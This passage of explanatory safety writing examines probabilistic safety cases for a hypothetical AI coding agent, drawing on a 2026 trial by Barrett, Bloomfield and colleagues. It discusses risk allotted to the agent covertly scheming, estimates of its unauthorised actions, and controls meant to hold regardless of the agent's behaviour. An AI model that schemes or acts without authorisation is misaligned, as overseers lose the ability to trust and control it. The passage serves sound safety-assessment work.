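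These two results can be described in terms of lower and upper probability. The paper lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower bound however the components depend on each other. The upper bound is the confidence in the weakest component, 0.6. If nobody knows how the components are related, the confidence is between 0 and 0.6, and 0.17 is correct only if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt independence, because the same team and budget may support all three activities. They also point out that a more thorough case has more components and so tends to score lower, which is a good reason not to compare safety cases by this number alone.

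*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a team's trial of a method for examining safety cases. In the trial, an imaginary robotics company wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, where unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The team allots 1 in 20,000 to harm involving human malice and the same to harm without it. It then splits the second share equally, with 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that the company doesn't intend.

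The arithmetic is simple, but the team acknowledges in its list of open problems that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 or assessed confidence in it. The draft also allocates the whole 1 in 40,000 to scheming through product code, leaving nothing for harm that the agent does directly to the company's systems. Such gaps are easier to spot in a numerical claim than in a statement that the risk is acceptable. During the trial, the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more controls and evidence. That was sensible given how little evidence they had, and it is safe because the agent is imaginary and not yet in use. Making the same change for an agent already in deployment would be a way of delaying the deployment decision.

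An estimated failure rate can support only part of such a claim. If the coding agent in the running example completed 100,000 sessions in three months, the range of means would imply 24 to 87 unauthorised actions. To keep the chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000, no more than about one in 240,000 of these actions could cause such harm at the lower estimate, or one in 870,000 at the upper. Even if all five failures in the audit were harmless, the exact 95% upper bound on the share that cause serious harm would be 45%. The rest of the claim has to rest on controls that work whatever the agent does, such as backups for deleted files or, in the robotics case, physical limits that software cannot override.
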